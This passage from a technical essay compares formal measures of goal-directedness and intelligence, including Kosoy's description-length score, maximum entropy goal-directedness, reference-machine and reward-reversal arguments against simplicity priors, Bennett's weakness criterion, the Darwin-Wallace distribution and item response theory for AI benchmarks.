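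This definition depends on the shortest matching policy, while the earlier score depends on the total weight of all matching policies. If a task has 64 perfect policies of 12 bits each and no shorter ones, the shortest has 12 bits. But a perfect agent scores only 6, assuming the weights of all policies sum to 1 before any rescaling. The earlier score therefore gives less credit for a goal that many policies achieve.

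The standard objection to inferring goals from behaviour is that every policy is optimal for some reward function, such as one that rewards the agent only as long as it has done exactly what the policy prescribes. In a discussion with Kosoy, one critic added that describing such a function takes hardly more than describing the policy, because a short wrapper turns any policy into one. Kosoy answered that her definition excludes these reward functions for that reason. A reward function that contains the policy is about as long as the policy, so g is near zero, and g is high only when the policy is much longer than its goal.

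The critic then asked how a policy could be much longer than its goal, since the wrapper also works in reverse and recovers the policy from the reward. Kosoy replied that this holds only for the contrived rewards. Other rewards can be far simpler than any policy that scores well on them, and those are the ones that give a policy a high g.

This answers the charge that the definition is empty, but it leads to a more serious problem, because "choose the actions that best serve U" is itself a short description of a policy. Kosoy at first thought this made description length useless for her purpose. She later noticed that with Solomonoff's prior the best policy is uncomputable, so no program can carry out that instruction exactly. But programs can still approximate it, and a commenter on her 2023 agenda used this to argue that some very capable agents would get low scores.

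Imagine a general planner that takes any goal U and a number n, which sets how much computation it may use. Its program has a length of at most

K(U) + K(n) + c

where c is the length of the planner itself. The number n can be astronomically large and still have a short description, because fast-growing functions name such numbers in very little space. Since the planner matches its own performance, subtracting K(U) leaves a g of at most K(n) + c. Crediting it with a different goal V is unlikely to help. If V is longer than U, the subtraction is larger. If V is shorter, the same planner aimed at V would presumably do at least as well, and the same bound applies. The commenter conceded that this last step may have exceptions. Even so, an agent that plans by brute force could outperform almost any other and still have a g no larger than the length of its search routine and its description of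 n.

Kosoy accepts the point and regards the version based on length alone as a toy model. Her more realistic version also penalizes the time and memory needed to run the policy, and the computation needed to produce it. Running times count by their logarithms, as in Hernández-Orallo's later measure of difficulty. The planner can then no longer count as simple, and neither can a rival that matches an agent only by running for an enormous time. The tester must also choose how heavily to penalize each resource. Kosoy believes that increasing these penalties can lower an agent's g by at most a constant.

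### The reference machine and the role of chance

Kosoy claims that changing the reference machine shifts g by at most a constant, as it does K. Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure has no such guarantee, since on some machines its top-scoring agent, AIXI, behaves stupidly, for example by always taking the same action. If g is infinite on one machine, meaning that no computable policy can match the agent, it is infinite on all of them.

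A similar bound holds for the score based on a prior. If K changes by at most c bits, each weight changes by a factor of at most 2^c, and so does the sum that normalises the weights. The score therefore changes by at most 2c bits. Because c can be hundreds of bits, this bound is small relative to a score of 100,000 bits but can be much larger than a score of 20 bits.

Any known program that does as well as the agent gives an upper bound on the agent's score. A lower bound is harder to establish, because it requires knowing that no collection of short programs does as well. Sampling can provide evidence only for low scores, since confirming even 30 bits takes about a billion draws.

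Kosoy conjectures that chance rarely produces intelligence. Formally, if a fixed procedure draws policies at random, their average g is at most a constant multiple of the procedure's complexity. Part of the reason is that, for a given goal and set of beliefs, the random procedure is itself a policy, and its expected utility is the average over the policies it produces. If one of those policies does no better than this average, the procedure does at least as well as that policy, so the policy's g for that goal cannot be higher than the procedure's complexity. The conjecture also has to cover policies that happen to do better than average, and goals that someone picks after seeing the policy.

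She is less confident about a related conjecture, that a sufficiently intelligent agent has a well-defined goal. In her first version, two different goals could give the same policy a high g, but the best policy for one had to be nearly the best for the other. She later wrote that she thought this formal statement was false, though another version might work. The 2023 agenda contains a similar conjecture, and a reader asked whether one could change the utility function in a situation the agent never reaches. In Go, for example, making one bizarre board position slightly worse should not change the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated. One can set the agent's utility function to zero after some action the agent never takes. A high g may therefore show that a policy is strongly goal-directed without determining what the agent would value in situations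 it avoids.

### Maximum entropy as the baseline

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a goal predicts an agent's actions compared with uniform guessing. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, they find the policy that reaches it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts what the agent does:

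MEG = the maximum, over these policies, of E[ Σ ( log p(action) − log(1/N) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, p is the probability that the predicting policy assigns to the action the agent took, and N is the number of options. For a single decision, the predicting policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β sets the policy's competence.

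In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and moves one way. If it always moves towards the cheese, the goal of getting cheese predicts every move and MEG is 1 bit. If it does so 80% of the time, MEG is about 0.28 bits. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the goal predicts its moves just as well. This last mouse would be a complete failure by Kosoy's score.

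In small environments, MEG is much easier to compute than anything that involves K. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. MEG fell as they made the agent's policy more random. MEG for the official goal also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to four and kept the agent optimal, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. MEG stayed high when they searched for the goal that best predicted the agent. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than the official one described its behaviour better.

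Contrived goals are a problem for MEG too. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a goal defined over its own actions. They avoid this by defining goals over other things, such as the agent's position, and mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative.

Leaving out the actions does not always help. Suppose an agent on an open grid moves ten times, always to the right, and the proposed goal is to finish ten squares to the right of the start. Only one sequence of ten moves achieves this, so with four directions MEG is 20 bits, the highest possible. The agent would score only a few bits against a simplicity prior, because the program "move right" is very short. The lower score seems better here, because nothing suggests that the agent would steer around an obstacle. MEG does better on the brute-force planner, giving it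 full credit if its goal predicts its actions, while a prior based on length alone gives it little.

Rajcic and Søgaard (*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, 2025) criticise MEG using several variations on the mouse example. In one there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and a random walk looks the same as a search for cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. They conclude that the definition is too permissive unless qualified. But if all policies have the same expected utility, the most random one chooses actions uniformly, so MEG is 0. Kosoy's score is also 0, because every draw does as well as the mouse. So neither measure gives evidence of a goal, which seems right in these cases.

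Their objection about the detail of a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food, and it may want it now or later. If these goals predict the same behaviour in the test, MEG cannot distinguish them. Kosoy's subtraction of K(U) partly answers the objection, because an extra condition on the goal raises the score only if it makes the agent's success rarer by more bits than it adds to K(U). Goals of similar length can still tie, and a change of reference machine could reverse a small difference.

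Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations they review become intractable as the number of possible decisions grows. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective, measurable property, only a sign of how well a formal model fits a system. Kosoy's claim about reference machines addresses part of this objection, because it limits how much the choice of machine can matter. The tester must still make other choices, such as where the agent ends and the environment begins, or how heavily to penalize computing time.

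## The case that simplicity alone says nothing about reward

Neither Hernández-Orallo nor Kosoy relies on short policies earning more reward than long ones, and sceptics argue that there is no general reason they should. A policy's length depends on the language used to describe it and its reward depends on the goal, so a tester can change either one without changing the other.

### The language decides which policies are short

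For any universal reference machine U and any policy π, we can build a second machine, U′, that reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 0, U′ runs π. If the bit is 1, U′ runs the rest of the program on U. U′ is also universal, because it can run any program for U by adding one bit to the front. On U′, π has a description length of 1 bit, which is shorter than that of any other policy.

In the coin-copying task, "always answer 0", "copy" and "opposite" had lengths of 4, 6 and 7 bits. The table shows how rebuilding the machine in this way changes the simplicity prior.

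| Reference machine | Lengths in bits | Average reward under the prior | Draws for an even chance of "copy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 6, 7 | 0.55 | 4 |
| Rebuilt to favour "opposite" | 5, 7, 1 | 0.04 | 48 |
| Rebuilt to favour "copy" | 5, 1, 8 | 0.96 | 1 |

The task and the policies are the same in all three rows.

*The Wrong Razor* (2026) shows more generally that, for any finite set of options, every distribution that gives each option a positive probability is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code. This code gives an option of probability p a code word of −log₂ p bits, rounded up. An option with probability 0.3 gets 2 bits and hence a weight of 0.25. Kraft's inequality guarantees that suitable code words exist. A tester could therefore defend almost any weighting of a finite population as a preference for simplicity.

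### Bad priors over environments

Leike and Hutter studied how much an unfavorable reference machine can harm AIXI. This agent gives each computable environment a weight based on its description length, updates the weights as it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. They constructed two priors that make AIXI perform very badly.

The "indifference prior" applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Every program for the rigged machine begins with m arbitrary bits, which serve as a mask. Wherever the mask has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the environment. All masks are equally likely, so the environment receives uniformly random actions whatever AIXI does. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI is indifferent among them.

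The "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow any computable policy π that its designer chooses. Let ξ be AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent obeys π, but pays nothing forever after the first disobedient action. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small number. As long as the agent obeys, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no experience counts against ν, and its share of AIXI's belief stays at 1/(1 + ε). If total reward lies between 0 and 1, a disobedient action has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε). AIXI therefore obeys whenever it expects more than ε from π. With ε = 0.01, it is 99% sure that disobedience leads to permanent zero reward, and it will follow π for an expected reward of 0.02.

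Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow a chosen policy π by assigning high probability to environments that give no reward after any departure from π. If the task is to predict bits and π gets only every third one right, AIXI with this prior earns an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing earns 1/2. Leike and Hutter also show that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, from acting at all.

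Most of this does not carry over to priors over policies. AIXI goes wrong because it acts on its prior and never tries the actions that would correct that prior. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), extra exploration can reduce the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that environment were real. A tester who draws policies already explores, because they run each policy in the real task and measure its reward. A bad prior over policies wastes draws, as in the second row of the table, but repeated draws will eventually find a good policy if the prior gives it any weight.

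One of Leike and Hutter's results applies to policies because it involves no prior. Suppose two policies act differently after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. Another environment reverses these rewards. So no policy, short or long, can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. Any advantage for short policies has to come from how the environments are selected.

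### What the invariance theorem can rescue

The usual reply to the argument from language is the invariance theorem, under which changing the machine changes a policy's description length by at most a constant c. The theorem guarantees that two policies keep their order only if their lengths differ by more than 2c. With c = 100, policies of 40 and 200 bits on one machine could have 140 and 100 bits on another. With a constant this large, the theorem doesn't guarantee the order of policies as short as those Hernández-Orallo tested. The first version of *The Wrong Razor* (April 2026) gives the same answer to this reply, that rankings of policies still depend on the machine.

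One could also accept only natural machines. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short interpreters in both directions between a candidate and an agreed reference machine. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The interpreter in the other direction has to contain a description of π, so the requirement would exclude machines rigged for complicated policies, but a machine rigged for "do nothing" could still pass. The requirement also leaves open which reference machine to use. Markus Müller tried to settle this by looking for a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another with probabilities based on the lengths of their interpreters, but he found that none exists.

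A better defence is that no machine can have more than 2^k policies of k bits or fewer, so a machine that favours some policies must disfavour others. The rigged machines work because their builder knew which policy to favour. A tester who chooses an ordinary programming language before seeing the tasks doesn't know this. The language may still happen to suit some tasks, but that has to be measured and can't be inferred from the existence of rigged machines.

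### Reversing the rewards

The second argument keeps the language fixed and changes the goal. Take a task μ with rewards between 0 and 1, and replace every reward r by 1 − r. The new task, μ̄, needs only a short wrapper around the old one, so its description grows by at most a constant. If a policy ignores its rewards, it acts in the same way in both tasks, and its average reward becomes

R̄(π) = 1 − R(π)

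The covariance between description length and reward then changes sign:

Cov(K, 1 − R) = −Cov(K, R)

Reversing a task's rewards leaves their spread the same, so a correlation of ρ becomes −ρ. For example, if the three coin policies count equally, the correlation is about −0.33 in the copying task and +0.33 in the reversed task. If a prior over tasks gives every task and its reversal the same weight, each pair contributes ½ρ − ½ρ = 0, so the average correlation over all tasks is zero in any language.

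The equal weights are essential. It is not enough that the reversed description is longer by only a constant, because a few bits can upset the balance. If μ̄ takes c bits more than μ and each task has a weight of 2^(−K), the average correlation for the pair is

ρ · (1 − 2^(−c)) / (1 + 2^(−c))

With c = 1, a third of the original correlation remains. With c = 5, 94% remains.

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021), Alexander and Hutter construct machines that give each environment and its reversal exactly equal weight. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and reversing an environment means changing the sign of each reward. Every program starts with one of two keywords. After the first, the machine runs the rest of the program as usual. After the second, it also flips the sign of every reward that goes in or out. Each environment therefore has the same description length as its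 reversal.

On such a machine, any policy that ignores its rewards has a Legg-Hutter score of exactly 0. A policy that always repeats one action, for example, may score well in one environment, but it scores equally badly in the same environment with the rewards reversed. This holds whether the policy takes 5 bits or 500 to describe, so among policies that ignore their rewards, description length is unrelated to average reward across environments.

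#### Policies that respond to rewards

A policy could start by copying the coin and switch between copying and opposing it each time it earns 0. In the copying task, it would never switch. In the reversed task, it would switch once, after the first step, and be right from then on. It would do well in both, so reversing the task would not turn its success into failure.

Alexander and Hutter deal with such cases by defining the dual of a policy, π̄, which acts as π would if it confused rewards with punishments. They prove that

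V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ)

The dual of the coin learner switches each time it succeeds and earns almost nothing in either task. If a population contains the dual of every policy, and each policy has the same length and weight as its dual, the correlation between length and reward reverses exactly. A wrapper turns any policy into its dual, so their lengths differ by at most a constant. But some correlation can remain if useful learners are a few bits shorter than their duals in the tester's language.

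Even with perfect matching, the result is only about average reward. The spread of rewards can still grow with length, as in Hernández-Orallo's illustration, so length and reward need not be independent.

### No free lunch, and a small one

The no-free-lunch theorems concern an optimiser that searches for the highest value of an unknown function on a finite set of points, checking one point at a time. They assume a stronger symmetry, that all functions are equally likely. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that, under this assumption, every optimiser that never repeats a point has the same average performance. The values it has seen give no information about the rest, so a method that climbs towards higher values finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that descends.

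Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint later showed that all optimisers perform equally by every measure if and only if two functions are equally likely whenever each value appears as often in one as in the other. Requiring only that a task and its reward-reversed version be equally likely is a much weaker condition. The coin learner still earns more on average across the two coin tasks than a policy that always copies. It would lose this advantage only if every assignment of rewards were equally likely, because past rewards would then carry no information about future ones.

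In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) replace the uniform distribution with one that weights each function in proportion to 2^(−K). They point out that nearly all functions are almost random, so a uniform distribution puts most of its weight on functions with no pattern for an optimiser to use.

They prove that some optimisers do better than others under the new distribution if the search space X is large enough. The proof uses needle functions, which equal 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the needle is at the first point, the function has a short description however large X is. With a million points, at least one other position takes about 19 bits to describe. Moving the needle there gives a function with the same set of values but a different weight, which violates Igel and Toussaint's condition.

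However, the advantage is small. For any computable optimiser, a short program can simulate it on every possible function and output the one on which it performs worst. The length of this program doesn't grow with X, so the worst case keeps a fixed share of the weight, and the expected number of checks needed to find the maximum grows in proportion to the number of points. For an optimiser with a 100-bit description, the constant in this bound is only about 2^(−100), and Everitt and colleagues warn against making too much of the bound.

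Everitt and colleagues prove the same linear growth for incomputable optimisers. If a needle is equally likely to be at any of a million points, every method needs about 500,000 checks on average. Yet any needle function can be described in about 20 bits plus a constant, while a typical function with values 0 and 1 takes about a million bits. They conclude that Kolmogorov complexity alone cannot characterise how hard a function is to optimise. For example, reversing a needle function gives a function that is 1 everywhere except at one point. Its description is hardly any longer, but the first check almost certainly finds a maximum.

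Their theorems put the simplicity prior on tasks, not on optimisers. They show that some optimisers benefit when simple functions are more likely, but not that these optimisers have short programs. The best optimiser under this prior is incomputable, so no program can implement it.

Testers can reply that they rarely treat a task and its reversal alike. Someone who builds a maze usually rewards the agent for getting out, not for staying inside. If the tester chooses the original from each pair with probability q, the average correlation is (2q − 1) times its value in the originals. With q = 0.95, the average is 90% of that value. This is a good reason to expect that the correlations in a real collection of tasks won't cancel. But testers who make this reply also concede that the correlation depends on which goals people choose, as the sceptic claimed.

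### Weakness instead of simplicity

Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) argues in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* that how well a rule generalises depends on what it allows, not on its simplicity, which is a property of its form. For example, the statement "all things are blue crabs" is short but rules out almost everything, and a long statement may rule out nothing.

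His formalism starts from a vocabulary, a finite set of basic facts that an agent can distinguish. A statement l is a set of these facts that can all be true together. Its weakness is the number of statements that contain it:

w(l) = |{ y : l ⊆ y }|

For Bennett, a policy is a statement that restricts which outputs an agent may give, though it can allow several. Its description length is the number of facts in it. The policy is correct for a task if it allows exactly the right outputs for the task's inputs.

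In his main example, two policies fit everything the learner has seen. One requires the fact z, and the other requires both j and k. The first is shorter, but the second is weaker, because four of the six complete statements in the example contain both j and k, while only two contain z.

Bennett assumes that all tasks are equally likely and that the learner has seen only part of a larger task. He then gives three propositions:

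- Choosing the weakest correct policy is sufficient to maximise the probability that it is also correct for the larger task.
- Choosing by weakness, or by some function of it, is also necessary.
- Choosing the shortest correct policy is neither necessary nor sufficient.

If n possible outputs lie outside the part the learner has seen, and a policy allows a of them, he calculates the probability as

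p = 2^a / 2^n

In the example, n is 3. The short policy allows none of the three outputs and the weak policy allows two, so their probabilities are 1/8 and 1/2.

A uniform distribution over tasks is the usual starting point for no-free-lunch results, so it is surprising that it favours any policy here. The advantage arises because Bennett's formula counts a policy as successful whenever it allows all the outputs that the larger task needs, even if it also allows wrong ones. His definition of a correct policy is stricter and requires exactly those outputs. Suppose there is one new input with two possible outputs. There are then four possible tasks: neither output is right, only the first is, only the second is, or both are. The formula assigns a probability of 1 to a policy that allows both outputs and 1/4 to a policy that allows neither. Under the strict definition, each of these policies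 is correct in exactly one of the four tasks.

In general, for any set of inputs, each policy matches exactly one set of correct outputs, so all policies that fit the examples have the same chance of being correct. Weak policies have an advantage only if excluding a needed output is worse than allowing a wrong one. *The Wrong Razor* comes closer to meeting this condition because it states the result for unseen requirements.

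#### The arithmetic experiment

Bennett also compared weakness and description length in an experiment. Each task was binary addition or multiplication, written as strings with 4 bits of input and 4 bits of output, so a complete task had 16 correct strings. His program saw some of the strings and searched for two logical rules that fitted them, the weakest and the shortest. It then used each rule to reconstruct all 16 strings, with one bit missing from each. He ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples and counted how often each rule reconstructed every string correctly.

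| Task | Examples seen | Weakest rule | Shortest rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% | 2.1 |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% | 5.0 |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% | 2.2 |

Bennett reported that the weakest rules generalised at 110–500% of the rate of the shortest. Bennett later described this in *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* as an improvement of 110–500%, but the correct figure is 10–400%. The two extremes are the least certain results. The low end comes from success rates of 11% and 10%, a difference well within the margin of error, and the high end rests on a handful of successes. With 10 or 14 examples, the weakest rules succeeded two to three times as often as the shortest.

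This is good evidence for weakness on these two tasks. It bears less directly on simplicity priors, because Bennett measured length as the number of items in a logical statement, using a vocabulary made for the experiment. The rules did not interact with an environment or earn rewards.

#### Why simple rules often work

Bennett accepts that simplicity and success often go together, and tries to explain why. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), Bennett imagines a vocabulary that contains every possible fact. Any statement is then equivalent to a single fact, so all behaviours are equally simple. Behaviours differ in simplicity only when the vocabulary is limited, as it must be in any finite body or computer.

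He then argues that useful vocabularies tend to give weak constraints short descriptions. People design programming languages to express what they often need, and natural selection favours organisms that can adapt. In his account, weakness causes success and also tends to make the rule short, so simplicity accompanies success without causing it. He compares this to how people who travel in ambulances are more likely to die, but only because serious injuries lead to both.

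Bennett (2025) repeats the explanation in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, a survey that contrasts "simp-maxing" with "w-maxing", his names for seeking simple rules and weak ones. Part of the association follows from his definitions, because adding a fact to a statement makes it longer and can only reduce the number of statements that contain it. His explanation otherwise fits the first argument well. If short programs do succeed more often in a language that people designed, the designers' choices may be the reason.

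#### The limits of weakness

Weakness is computable for a finite vocabulary, but Bennett (2022) says in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* that the main limitation is how much computation it requires. A vocabulary of n facts can have up to 2^n statements.

It also depends on the vocabulary, much as description length depends on the reference machine. Bennett now calls weakness "freedom", because people disliked the old name, and Bennett (2026), in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, gives a formula for policies that allow certain outputs in each context:

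w(π) = Π_c (2^(a_c) − 1)

Here a_c is the number of outputs that π allows in context c. A context in which π allows one output contributes a factor of 1. If that output is split into two finer ones and π allows both, the factor becomes 3, although the agent's behaviour is the same. Bennett answers that an agent's body fixes its vocabulary, and *The Wrong Razor* argues that weakness then stays the same under every change of code. This helps less with software policies, because the tester decides which of their outputs count as different.

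The 2026 paper also tests the idea on neural networks trained with Explorative Modeling, a method that generates several candidate outputs at each step and learns from the one closest to the example. In 144 training runs, using more candidates raised the measured freedom or left it at its maximum. Bennett then selected models from the same pools, either by freedom or by their validation results. Selecting by freedom gave better results in 29 of 30 cases when the test conditions differed from those in training. The freedom method had access to unlabelled inputs from the wider task. The experiment supports weakness but doesn't test simplicity, because it compared freedom with validation and not with description length.

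The formula is awkward for someone who samples ordinary policies, because it gives every deterministic policy a weakness of 1. Such a policy allows exactly one action in each context. "Always answer 0", "copy" and "opposite" therefore all have the same weakness, but they earn rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0 respectively. A policy that chooses by tossing its own coin allows both actions after either observation, so it has a weakness of 9, and it earns 0.5. Bennett would exclude every policy except "copy" as incorrect, but that selects the policy by correctness alone, without using weakness.

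## The case for weighting policies by success

A simplicity prior sets each policy's weight before any policy has acted. Some researchers would rather use a population already shaped by success. Most agents that a system meets outside a test exist because they survived or because someone found them worth building, so a test population should reflect that selection.

### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

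Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, object that simplicity weighting leaves out social life. A universal distribution includes some environments with other agents, and a few with intelligent ones, but for many reference machines the probability of drawing such an environment is almost zero. The researchers compare defining intelligence this way to defining it for agents on Mars.

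Drawing the other agents separately doesn't help much if they also come from a universal distribution. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes an earlier design that placed two such agents in each environment. The agents were so unsophisticated that any social behaviour was very difficult to find.

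The 2011 paper keeps the simplicity prior as a starting point and then applies selection. The result is the Darwin-Wallace distribution, which the process builds in these steps:

1. Draw an environment μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)) and m agents, each with weight 2^(−K(π)).
2. Let all the agents act, and work out each one's average reward so far, R, on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. Remove each agent with probability d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε.
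4. Replace each dead agent with a new one.
5. With a small fixed probability c, replace the environment but keep the agents.
6. Repeat from step 2. The distribution after i rounds is the Darwin-Wallace distribution of degree i.

In the death formula, δ sets how much reward affects survival, and ε is the risk that even a perfect agent faces.

The coin-copying task shows how the weights move. On the new scale, "always answer 0" earns about 0, "copy" earns 1 and "opposite" earns −1. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, their chances of dying in each round are 26%, 1% and 51%. Suppose that the environment never changes, that each policy's average reward is constant, and that replacements come from the simplicity prior w. The weight of a policy in the next round is then

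q_(i+1)(π) = q_i(π) · (1 − d(π)) + D_i · w(π)

where D_i is the share of all agents that die in round i. In the first round D is 0.237, so the weight of "copy" rises from 0.182 to 0.182 × 0.99 + 0.237 × 0.182 = 0.223.

| Policy | K(π), bits | Start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 4 | 73% | 71% | 48% | 13% |
| Copy | 6 | 18% | 22% | 49% | 86% |
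| Opposite | 7 | 9% | 7% | 3% | 1% |

When policies are weighted by success, the average reward of a randomly drawn policy rises from 0.09 to 0.85. Weight and reward are related by construction, because a policy's long-run weight is proportional to w(π)/d(π). Reversing the task would therefore give "opposite" a long-run share of 74% under success weighting, while leaving a simplicity prior unchanged.

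This formula also limits how much description length success can offset. The worst policy is 51 times as likely to die as the best, so success can offset about 5.7 bits. A perfect policy that is 10 bits longer than the worst policy will therefore always be rarer. Setting ε to zero removes the limit, because a perfect policy then never dies.

The paper also allows replacements to come from the current population, in which case success compounds. If the population held only "always answer 0" and a perfect policy 30 bits longer, the perfect policy would catch up in about 90 rounds. This calculation tracks probabilities, though, and in an actual run with a hundred agents, a policy with a starting weight of about one in a billion would almost certainly never appear. The process has no mutation or inheritance, so a complex policy can only arise from a random draw, not from small improvements to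 a simple one.

Step 5 favours agents that adapt. If the environment kept switching between the copying task and its reverse, "copy" would average about 0 over a long life, no better than "always answer 0". The coin learner, which changes its answer after a failure, would lose only one reward per switch.

#### Free choices and computing cost

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and their co-authors admit that their Darwin-Wallace distribution has "so many options and is uncomputable in so many ways" that a practical alternative is needed. A tester has to choose two reference machines, the number of agents, the number of rounds, the death formula and the rate at which environments change. Even with a computable measure of complexity, the calculation would be intractable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also note that some reference machine might give a simplicity prior that approximately matches the distribution,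 but that finding this machine would be much like defining the distribution in the first place.

Their alternative is to select agents through tests. Agents that score well at one level join the environments for the next level, which become more socially demanding. This is meant to address a circular problem that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe, in which the difficulty of a social test depends on the intelligence of the other agents, but measuring that intelligence also requires a test.

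Their experiments show how much an agent's reward depends on the other agents. Agents moved around a space of nine cells, in which one special agent left positive rewards and another left negative ones. Three learning algorithms first played alone, and after 10,000 steps their average reward was approaching the 0.5 or slightly more earned by a simple rule that follows the positive agent. When the three learners competed with a random mover, that simple rule and an oracle that foresaw the positive agent's next move, they did no better than the random mover.

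Strong opponents were not the main cause, since the learners still averaged less than 0.02 after 10,000 steps when the random mover was the only additional agent. Two of them came close to 0.2 without the random mover, but they also had 100,000 steps, so this comparison doesn't show how much the random mover hurt their results. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues explain that every additional agent multiplies the number of situations these learners have to tell apart.

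These results complicate the idea of a policy's reward in a task, because in a social environment R(π) depends on which other policies are present. Changing the population therefore changes the rewards as well as the weights.

### Priors over agents and environments together

The starting distribution multiplies the weight of the environment by the weights of the agents, which treats them all as independent. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that agents and environments are not independent in the real world or in evolution, but they assume independence so they can analyse the distributions separately. The later distributions are also products, even though the environments have by then influenced which agents survive.

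*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops the assumption that the agent and its environment are independent. Its prior is over whole universes, each containing both, and gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Suppose the environment consists of a 200-bit game and an opponent with the same 1,000-bit policy as the agent. Describing the agent and environment separately takes 1,000 + 1,200 = 2,200 bits. A single program for the universe takes only about 1,200 bits because it can use the same policy twice. The joint prior therefore gives this pair about 2^1,000 times as much weight as a prior that treats them as independent.

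The paper proves that a universal prior of this kind always produces positive mutual information between the policy and the environment, so knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It explains that agents may be similar in practice because they have a common origin, as when several AI systems use the same base model, or because they separately arrive at similar solutions to the same problem.

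The prior describes what an agent should believe about its world. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, an agent with these beliefs can take its own choice to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. A tester could also draw pairs of policies and environments from such a prior, and would then find similar agents much more often.

A program that contains a model of the environment can use it to find the best action or the worst one, and the two versions have almost the same length. For example, "copy" and "opposite" both depend on the observation, yet they earn the highest and lowest rewards. A joint prior makes policies that are related to their environment more likely whether or not they succeed, so it still needs something like the death formula to favour the successful ones.

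### Estimating difficulty from real agents

Testers can avoid simulating selection by using agents that already exist. Psychologists do this with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of test questions from the answers of a reference population. For a task with difficulty b and an agent with ability θ, the standard two-parameter model is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The parameter a, called discrimination, sets how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. An agent whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a = 1 and 88% if a = 2. The simpler Rasch model uses the same a for every task.

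This runs into the circularity that Hernández-Orallo wanted to avoid, since nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) uses a method from Allan Birnbaum that starts with a guess at the abilities, such as each agent's number of correct answers. It estimates the task parameters from that guess, re-estimates the abilities from the task parameters, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

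This procedure gives consistent estimates but not an absolute scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that adding the same number to every ability and difficulty, or stretching the scale and adjusting *a* to match, leaves all predictions unchanged. They therefore fix the zero and the unit with one benchmark, the common-sense reasoning test WinoGrande. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index based on the same method. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 150.

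The results can reveal faults in a test. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo analysed about 40 game-playing techniques on 49 Atari games, counting a technique as successful if it reached human level. They excluded eight games because all the techniques succeeded or all failed. Four of the other 41 had negative discrimination, meaning that weaker techniques were more likely to succeed than stronger ones. One was *Tennis*, which also had the highest estimated difficulty. A possible reason is that a player can avoid losing many points by never serving.

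#### Populations of current AI systems

Ho and colleagues fitted the model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, treating each benchmark as a single item. Others work with individual tasks. *CWE-bench* (2026) applies a Rasch model to 11 agents that each attempted 250 computer security tasks four times. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, wanted to combine four coding benchmarks, but few agents had taken more than one of them. They split each agent's ability into one part for its language model and another for its scaffold, the software that supplies the model with tools and instructions:

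P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)

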